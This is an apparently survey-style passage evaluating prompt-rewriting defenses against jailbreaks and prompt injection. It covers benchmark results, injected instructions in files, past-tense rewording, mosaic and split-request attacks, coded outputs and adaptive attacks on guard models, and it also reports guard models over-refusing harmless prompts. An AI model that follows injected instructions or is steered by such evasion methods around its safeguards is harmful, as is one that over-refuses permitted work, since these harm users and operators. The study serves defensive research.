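Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, describe the model's input as an instruction s followed by data x. The attacker replaces x with altered data x̃, so that the model receives

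p = s ⊕ x̃,

where ⊕ joins two pieces of text. In their example, a hiring manager asks whether a résumé shows three years of experience with a programming tool, and the applicant has added a line telling the model to say yes.

Against prompt injection, a paraphraser rewrites the untrusted data x̃ and leaves the instruction s unchanged. The new wording is meant to break up the sequence an attacker relies on, such as a false sign that the first task is finished followed by a new instruction. Liu and colleagues tested ten defenses, including paraphrasing and retokenization, against five attacks on ten models and seven tasks. They judged none of the ten sufficient. The preventive defenses, which include paraphrasing and retokenization, had limited effect, substantially reduced performance when there was no attack, or both.

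Paraphrasing probably works worse against prompt injection than against jailbreaks, because an injected instruction may already be in plain English and ask for something ordinary, such as sending a file to an address. The instruction is dangerous because of who wrote it. A faithful paraphrase keeps the instruction but may drop the quotation marks or comment symbols that showed where it came from. The paraphraser may also follow the instruction instead of paraphrasing it.

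*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a much more realistic test. Its agents work in an isolated computer, issuing one shell command at a time to complete tasks such as debugging a program or setting up a server. The attacks are placed in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across the full benchmark of 40 tasks, 56 attacks and 19 models.

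The team compared defenses on five models, using 20 of the attacks and up to ten of the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable. One defense, which they call input transformation, paraphrases what the agent reads. The others in the table add an explicit warning against injected instructions, mark where outside content begins and ends, or use a guard model.

| Defense | Average attack success rate |
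|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Explicit warning | 14.3% |
| Markers around outside content | 25.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |

Paraphrasing lowered attack success by an average of 16.3 points across five models, but attack success rose by 2.5 points on GPT-4o-mini and by 4.9 on Qwen2.5 14B. The other three models must therefore have improved by an average of about 30 points. Four of the five models were tested on only seven tasks with this defense, or at most 140 combinations of task and attack, so the two increases could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain why those two models didn't improve at all when the other three improved so much.

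The true rates may be higher, because GPT-4o-mini, which labeled the outcomes, tended to miss successful attacks when compared with human raters. But when the team replayed successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22% worked again.

The main analysis gives no figure for paraphrasing's effect on task completion. That effect can't be inferred from the attack results, because the effects of other defenses on task completion varied so much. The explicit warning raised it by 42.4 points on one model and lowered it by 16.9 on another. Paraphrasing can clearly remove details an agent needs. An agent needs a file's exact text to edit it, and the line number and software version to fix an error. Rewording an error message without those details can make the problem impossible to find. An agent that issues 25 commands also needs 25 more calls to a paraphraser,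 some of them on long files.

The warning and the markers leave the data unchanged and did better on average. On this evidence, an operator worried about instructions hidden in data has little reason to start with a paraphraser.

### Harmless requests that a rewrite can spoil

A language model that rewrites prompts tends to keep the general meaning and lose the exact form. Many ordinary requests depend on the form:

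| Kind of request | Example | What the rewriter may do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Which word is misspelled in this sentence? | Correct the spelling |
| Code | Why does this loop never stop? | Repair the loop or describe it in prose |
| Quotation | Which novel opens with this sentence? | Replace the words that identify it |
| Poetry | Does this line have ten syllables? | Change the number of syllables |
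| Worked examples | Label this review in the same way as the three above | Summarize the reviews and lose the layout to copy |
| Long document | Which clause of this contract covers late payment? | Drop the clause numbers |
| Ciphers | What kind of cipher is this? | Decode the text and remove the evidence |

These are invented examples, and neither survey measured any of the seven kinds separately. The closest measurements are for formatting instructions, tested with FollowBench and IFEval. Losses on these tests ranged from about 6 points with SmoothLLM to 60 with response backtranslation. SemanticSmooth's largest loss was also on a test of this kind.

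The losses have different causes, so instructing a rewriter to be more careful helps with only some of them. An instruction to copy code and quoted text unchanged would protect the loop and the novel, but it would also let attackers pass disguised text through untouched by making it look like code or a quotation. A question about a cipher is even harder to protect, because the normalizer is supposed to decode the text.

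In a checking design, these losses affect the user only when the rewritten version triggers a refusal. A question about the spelling of a harmless sentence should still be answered, but a question about a cipher might be refused if its plain text mentions a weapon.

Long documents take a lot of time and computation in either design because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. If a user submits a contract of 10,000 tokens and needs an answer of 200, a complete rewrite means generating 10,200 tokens instead of 200, about 51 times as many. A summary would require generating fewer tokens but lose more detail.

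### Counting the extra calls

The number of model calls is a rough measure of overhead that doesn't depend on hardware. The table counts the calls for a harmless prompt that passes every check, including the call that answers it. The next column gives the longest chain of calls that must run one after another, assuming everything else runs in parallel. The times are from earlier tests and compare each defense with the undefended model.

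| Defense | Calls | Longest chain | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding by rule | 1 | 1 | Almost unchanged |
| Retokenization | 1 | 1 | 1.09 times |
| Paraphrasing | 2 | 2 | 1.67 times |
| Intention analysis in two stages | 2 | 2 | 1.7 times |
| Response backtranslation | 3 | 3 | 2.1 to 2.2 times |
| Rewriting guardrail | 4 | 4 | – |
| DoubtProbe | 5 | 3 | 1.05 times |
| SmoothLLM with ten copies | 10 | 1 | About 11 times |
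| SemanticSmooth with ten copies | 30 | 3 | 72 times |

The times come from different models, prompts and machines, so only large differences are meaningful. The figure of 72 is especially inflated because it comes from the test on a single processor. Calls also differ in size. Asking a model whether an answer is a refusal takes a few tokens, while rewriting a contract takes thousands.

The delay from a defense such as SmoothLLM depends heavily on how the operator runs it. Hong and colleagues measured 104.4 seconds per run for SmoothLLM, compared with 79.9 for JailGuard, 15.1 for response backtranslation and 5.6 for a keyword filter that calls no extra model. In tests by Wang, Ji and colleagues, most guardrails, apparently including SmoothLLM, added no more than about half a second. SmoothLLM's ten copies of the prompt don't depend on one another, so a system with spare capacity can process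 them at the same time. The user then waits little longer than usual, but the operator still pays to process all ten.

### Rewriting only the prompts that a detector flags

Jain and colleagues' proposal to rewrite only the prompts that a detector flags would reduce both the expense and the damage. If the detector flags a share f of prompts and the full defense takes k calls, the average is

calls per prompt = (1 − f) × 1 + f × k,

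plus the cost of the detector. With 5% of prompts flagged, the rewriting guardrail would average 1.15 calls instead of 4, and SemanticSmooth 2.45 instead of 30. The other 95% of prompts would reach the target model unchanged.

This works only for disguises that the detector notices. Wang, Ji and colleagues tested a perplexity filter with a threshold similar to the one Jain and colleagues used. It had the lowest false positive rate of all 13 configurations and flagged 96% of the GCG prompts aimed at Vicuna. It flagged only 38% of those aimed at Llama 3, and not one prompt from the other eight attacks on either model. (Hong and colleagues list a perplexity filter too, but theirs scores the model's answers, so its results don't apply here.)

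A guard model can detect a broader range of attacks, but it is not well suited to choosing which prompts to normalize. In tests on Llama 3, WildGuard judged the prompts alone and flagged 97% of the jailbreaks collected online, half of the DrAttack prompts, which split a request into harmless-looking parts, and about 20% of the requests in Bengali. A normalizer could help most with the last two kinds, but it would never receive the prompts that WildGuard missed. Rewriting after a guard model can still be useful for rechecking prompts that were wrongly flagged. WildGuard flagged more than 10% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, and some of those might pass once a rewriter had stated plainly what the user wanted.

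Canonicalization works better with a detector that checks for the form of a disguise rather than its content. A pattern for Base64 can trigger a decoder, and a language detector can trigger a translator. Both checks take little compute and neither has to recognize a harmful request, but people who write in the translated languages experience all of the added delay and errors. Fluent jailbreaks in ordinary English have no such marker, so an operator who wants to rewrite them has to rewrite nearly every prompt.

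## What a normalizer cannot undo

Some harmful requests would get through even if an operator rewrote every prompt. Canonicalization works only if the normalizer recovers the request and the safety check then rejects it, and there are five common reasons why this fails:

| Cause | What reaches the safety check |
|---|---|
| The target model can read a form that the normalizer can't | The disguise, unchanged or garbled |
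| The attacker spreads the request over several messages or sources | One part of the request |
| The disguise is part of the meaning | A plain English request with the pretext still in it |
| Each part of the request is harmless alone | A harmless question, correctly restated |
| The check wouldn't refuse the plain request either | The harmful request in plain words |

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families by how they work. Only one covers encodings, misspellings and similar tricks. The others, which include role-play, false claims of authority, persuasion and distraction, mostly use ordinary language, so they give a normalizer little unusual text to correct. The number of families doesn't measure how many attacks a normalizer would miss, because attackers use some families more often than others.

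### Forms that only the target model can read

A disguise is most dangerous when the target model can read it and the normalizer can't. If neither can, the attacker gets no useful answer. Image tests by Broomfield and colleagues show how much the ability to read a disguise can vary between models. On average, the models understood about 45% of requests in Welsh or Tamil text, but 3% when the text appeared in images. Attacks using these images succeeded 8.6% of the time, compared with 22.4% for similar attacks in English.

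GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 86% of requests written in Welsh in a single image, while none of the other five models exceeded 18%. A normalizer built on one of those five might have been unable to read many of the images that GPT-4o could. An operator can also create such a gap accidentally by upgrading the target model but not the normalizer.

### Requests in pieces

Many attacks take several messages. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 master's students attack a small Italian and English model and collected 1,364 conversations, averaging about three adversarial prompts each. They note that the harmful intent in such attacks may become explicit only late in the conversation. A normalizer that rewrites each message separately can restate each one correctly and still miss harmful intent that is clear only when the messages are read together. It can also miss that intent if part of the request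 is in an uploaded file it never receives.

Giving the normalizer the whole conversation helps, but it takes much more computation. If a user sends 20 messages of 300 tokens each, rewriting each message once generates about 6,000 tokens, while rewriting everything so far after each new message generates about 63,000. Summaries would be shorter, but they could drop the detail that connects one message to another.

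Even normalizing the whole conversation isn't enough if the attacker splits a request into harmless parts and asks for each in a separate conversation. Suppose a school tells its tutoring assistant not to solve tonight's homework, which is to find the area of an L-shaped room. A student divides the room into two rectangles, asks for the area of each in a separate conversation, and adds the answers. The normalizer restates both questions accurately, but no rewrite could reveal the homework problem because neither question contains it.

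### Pretexts and permitted requests

A faithful paraphrase keeps a prompt's fictional frame, as happened when GPT-3.5 paraphrased a PAIR prompt. Removing the frame would distort honest requests. For example, "Write a scene in which a retired burglar tells his nephew why he gave up crime" could become a request to explain burglary, which a model might refuse.

Asking a model to look past a prompt's framing and identify the intention behind it has had mixed results. Yin and colleagues tested a defense that uses a second model to do this. It reduced the success rate of PAIR prompts from 45.1% to 15.9%, but that of DAN prompts, which rely on role-play, only from 42.8% to 37.4%. Llama Guard 2 reduced the DAN success rate to 13.9%, but it also refused an average of 59% of the harmless prompts in two test sets, so it seems to have stopped the role-plays largely by refusing many prompts of all kinds.

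The last cause in the table applies even to undisguised requests. As with Alpaca, recovering a plain harmful request doesn't help if the check accepts it. Later models do better, but in Yin and colleagues' tests Llama 3.1 70B still answered 11 of 100 plain harmful requests.

### The problem of tense

Tense is the hardest case because the same change can be a disguise or an honest part of the question. For *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 Turbo turn each into a question about how people had done the thing in the past. They tried up to 20 versions of each request and counted a success if any version got a harmful answer. They then repeated the test with questions about the future. GPT-4 judged the answers:

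| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |

Other judges gave lower figures for past-tense requests to GPT-4o (65% and 73%), but the pattern was the same. All these models are old, but *PAST2HARM* (2026) argues that the weakness will persist in any model whose refusal training lacks variety in tense.

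The future tense worked less well than the past, so unfamiliar grammar is probably not the whole explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may include more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent. The second possibility is a problem for normalizers because questions about history usually are more innocent.

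A normalizer that puts requests into the present tense might turn "How did three prisoners escape from Alcatraz in 1962?" into "How can I escape from prison?" In a design that replaces the prompt with the rewrite, the user would get a refusal or an answer to the wrong question. In a design that only checks the rewrite, a refusal would block an ordinary history question. A normalizer that keeps the past tense would avoid these errors, but it would also leave the disguise in place when a harmful request is phrased in the past tense.

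Broomfield and colleagues treat a change of tense as preserving meaning. That is reasonable when the writer only wants instructions, but a historian who asks the same question wants something else. The text alone may not show which of them wrote it. If whether a change of tense preserves the meaning depends on the writer's purpose, no definition of a faithful rewrite can settle it, because the normalizer has no information about the writer.

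Rewriting prompts into the present tense could still help a weak filter. The input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked an average of 78% of the harmful requests in the present tense but only 27% in the past tense. Restoring the present tense might recover much of that difference. Nobody has measured how many history questions the filters would then also block.

Training involves the same trade-off. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They tested the resulting models on the other 50 harmful requests and measured over-refusal on 100 borderline but harmless requests about similar topics.

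| Refusals as a share of training data | Past-tense attack success | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mixture that nearly eliminated the attack also made the model refuse at least 22% of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data would improve this trade-off, which seems plausible given how few examples they used. The harmless requests weren't specifically about history, so the refusal rate for harmless historical questions could be higher or lower.

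Harm is easier to judge from the answer than from the question, because the same question could prompt either an account of a famous escape or a practical plan for a new one, and the two differ in detail. The o1 models often gave less specific answers to past-tense requests, so some of the answers that the judge counted as successes would have been of little use to an attacker.

### The argument that perfect checking is impossible

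Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that some of these failures have no complete solution. By censorship they mean any mechanism that decides whether a text is permissible and replaces it if not. Their main proof concerns a check on a model's answers and depends on three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes, such as a cipher.
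- If a text is impermissible, a coded version is impermissible too, provided that the user can decode it.
- The check doesn't know which codes the user can decode.

Suppose the check permits text A and forbids text B. Some reversible code turns B into A, so if a user asked the model to write B in that code, the model would output A. A check that receives only A can't rule out that this happened, so by the second assumption it must forbid A. The same reasoning applies to every permitted text, so the check must either permit everything or forbid everything.

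A normalizer cannot decode a message written in a prearranged code unless it has the code. "The library opens at nine" could stand for any forbidden sentence, and nothing in the words would reveal this.

Glukhov and colleagues give a separate argument about programs, based on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no procedure can determine for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Perfect canonicalization of programs is impossible for a related reason. It would give two programs the same canonical form exactly when they behave alike, so comparing the forms would show whether any two programs are equivalent, and no procedure can do that in every case.

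They also describe mosaic prompts, in which a user obtains harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them. In their notation, an impermissible text w has permissible parts e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that combines them:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

In the simple case of the L-shaped room, e₁ and e₂ are the two areas, and S is the instruction to add them. A check that receives one part at a time has no access to S or to the other parts.

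In the most extreme version, the check permits only two outputs. The user assigns 0 to one and 1 to the other, then asks for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. If the model never makes a mistake, the user can recover the whole text over enough conversations.

### What the argument means for a practical system

The proof rules out a perfect check under its assumptions, but it doesn't show how often an imperfect one would fail. Glukhov and colleagues make a similar point about Rice's theorem, which strictly applies only to machines with unlimited memory. They compare this to virus detection, where programs catch many viruses even though no general solution exists.

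The proof also covers only checks that receive the answer alone. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out checking the prompt, either by itself or together with the answer. This matters because the attacker normally has to describe the code in the prompt. A capable normalizer can use that description to decode the request, and a guard model can treat it as a warning. Mosaic prompts remain a problem for both kinds of check.

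Assuming that a model can apply any code also overestimates the attacker, at least for now. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much two attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's ability. Both attacks scattered a request among other text and made the model disguise its answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing would give 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

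The disguise would therefore make the model's answers much less reliable for an attacker who needs technical instructions. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the large difference between the two attacks suggests someone could find others that reduce reliability less. Models are also getting better at following complicated instructions, which brings them closer to what the proof assumes.

An attacker needs knowledge of the problem to use mosaic prompts. The student with the L-shaped room had to see that it could be split into rectangles, which was most of the problem. The model may only save time for someone who already knows which pieces are needed and how they fit together, while a novice may not know what to ask. Glukhov and colleagues recognize this limit but note that the model itself may sometimes supply the structure.

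Extracting text one bit at a time is even less practical. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 conversations, and a few errors could spoil it. Each prompt would also have to describe the forbidden text, which gives an input check 8,000 chances to detect it. The argument is a good reason to distrust any claim of complete protection, but a much weaker reason to expect that a limited attacker will get through a particular system.

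### Ten tries instead of one

Most attackers don't need a theorem if they can keep trying. In the invented example of a normalizer that recovers 90% of disguised requests, the defense blocked 86.5% of harmful prompts. If an attacker makes ten independent tries, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.865¹⁰ ≈ 0.77.

To keep that chance down to 10%, the defense would have to block about 99% of individual tries.

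In practice, repeated tries are rarely independent, because some requests get through much more easily than others. In the extreme case, 13.5% of requests would always pass and the rest never would, so ten tries would succeed no more often than one. If each request has its own fixed chance of passing and the average is 13.5%, ten tries succeed between 13.5% and 77% of the time.

The past-tense experiment falls between these extremes. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 57 of the 100 requests on the first try and to 88 within 20 tries. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, almost all the requests would have succeeded within 20 tries. For most models, the success rate began to level off after about ten tries.

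These calculations assume that the attacker learns nothing from a refusal. An attacker who learns from refusals can improve the odds with each try and exceed 77%. For instance, an attacker who suspects that a normalizer removes odd characters can put the request in a story instead, which the normalizer will keep. In a checking design, the attacker can also look for wording that sounds harmless when restated, since the target model will still receive the original.

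The few tests of adaptive attacks on normalizers are discouraging. Jain and colleagues got an adversarial string through a paraphraser when they had its parameters, and paraphrasing gave Vicuna no measurable protection once PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended system. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) overcame 12 published defenses with stronger adaptive attacks, with success rates above 90% against most of the defenses. None of the 12 was a normalizer, so those rates don't carry over directly to canonicalization.

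### Stronger normalizers and stricter refusals

Broomfield and colleagues recommend a normalizer at least as capable as the target model. This addresses forms that only the target can read, but they didn't test weaker or stronger normalizers. A more capable normalizer doesn't help with a story or a harmless fragment, because the normalizer already understands those. Broomfield and colleagues accept that many attacks would remain even if models treated every pair of equivalent prompts alike, because those attacks use entirely different instructions.

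An operator can also refuse any prompt the normalizer can't restate faithfully. DoubtProbe does this when its reconstruction of a prompt loses content. On its own, this check reduced the average success rate of four sets of optimized prompts from 26.3% to 3.8%, but it did little against role-play.

Such a policy would most burden people with unusual but legitimate material, such as someone studying a historical cipher. The harmless test sets probably contain few prompts like theirs.

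### Limiting repeated tries

Glukhov and colleagues recommend borrowing from computer security, including monitoring users and restricting what untrusted ones can do. A simple restriction is to limit retries. In the invented example, allowing three independent tries instead of ten would reduce the attacker's chance of success from 77% to 35%. But limiting retries doesn't stop attacks that succeed on the first try, which made up 57 of the 88 successes in the past-tense test on GPT-4o.

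Evaluations of canonicalization defenses have concentrated on the prompts themselves and have not measured the effect of suspending users after repeated refusals. An attacker with several accounts could get around suspensions, while ordinary users could be suspended by mistake. If a system wrongly refused 2% of harmless prompts and suspended anyone after three refusals, about a third of users who sent 100 harmless prompts would lose access, assuming the mistakes were independent. Someone who rewords a question after a mistaken refusal also looks rather like an attacker trying a new way to disguise a harmful prompt.

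### Checking the answer along with the prompt

Response backtranslation can fail on a coded answer because the model that infers the prompt from the answer isn't given the original prompt, which explains the code. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, tried to solve this problem with a guard model they call an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the answer in the context of the prompt as the target model writes its answer.

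A guard that reads the target model's answer can catch some requests that arrive in fragments, because the model often reassembles the fragments at the start of its answer, as a normalizer would. A guard that has read the instruction to substitute a word may also be able to interpret the substitute, even if it means nothing by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack this system and an older one that checked prompts and answers separately. The attackers had to find a single method to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted a method as a serious vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

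| System | Attack queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |

The rate fell by about half, but the numbers are small. At the older system's rate, the attackers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, so finding only two could be chance. The time needed for the most serious attacks also suggests that the newer system is harder to break. Four methods got the older system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. Only one method did so on the newer system, and it took 100 hours.

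Checking answers is also better suited to the problem of tense than rewriting the question, because the guard can judge how much practical detail the answer contains. It helps less against harmless fragments spread across separate conversations, where both the prompts and the answers look innocent.

### Training the guard on many disguises

A developer can also leave the prompt unchanged and train the guard model to recognize more forms of it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's earlier version of this approach. It starts with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generates example requests and answers for each kind. The team then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, separately and in combination.

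This reverses canonicalization, which reduces many forms to one before the check. The developers generate many forms of each example before training, and the guard learns to give them all the same label. Users are then not harmed by a bad rewrite. The guard must still generalize to disguises outside its training data, just as a normalizer must handle unfamiliar codes.

Sharma and colleagues also trained the prompt guard to block attempts to set up a code. The attacker in Glukhov and colleagues' proof would normally have to try this. A second guard reads the answer as the target model writes it and can stop it at any token.

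The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, although some attackers did extract harmful information. The prototype refused too many harmless prompts for ordinary use. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of its training data, compared with 14% without the guards. It increased refusals on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

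These are strong results, and the human tests allowed attackers to adapt, which most tests of normalizers did not. But they come from the company that built the system, and they cover a narrow subject where forbidden content can be listed in some detail. They also don't show how much of the benefit came from varied training examples and how much from checking the answers.

Cunningham and colleagues later reduced the compute needed by having a lightweight guard screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a stronger guard. In the final version, the lightweight guard reads the target model's internal activity. That version flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

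An earlier two-stage version had passed a similar test, but experts outside the paid program still found methods that worked across the forbidden questions. Finding them took considerable effort and automated tools.

Most of the variations in Sharma and colleagues' training data change a request's wording, but developers can also vary the course of a conversation. *UniGuard* (2026) describes generating training conversations in which a user starts with a harmless topic and gradually moves towards risky details, or responds to a refusal by asking again in translation or as fiction. Such examples could teach a guard to recognize a pattern across several messages that a normalizer working on one message at a time would miss.
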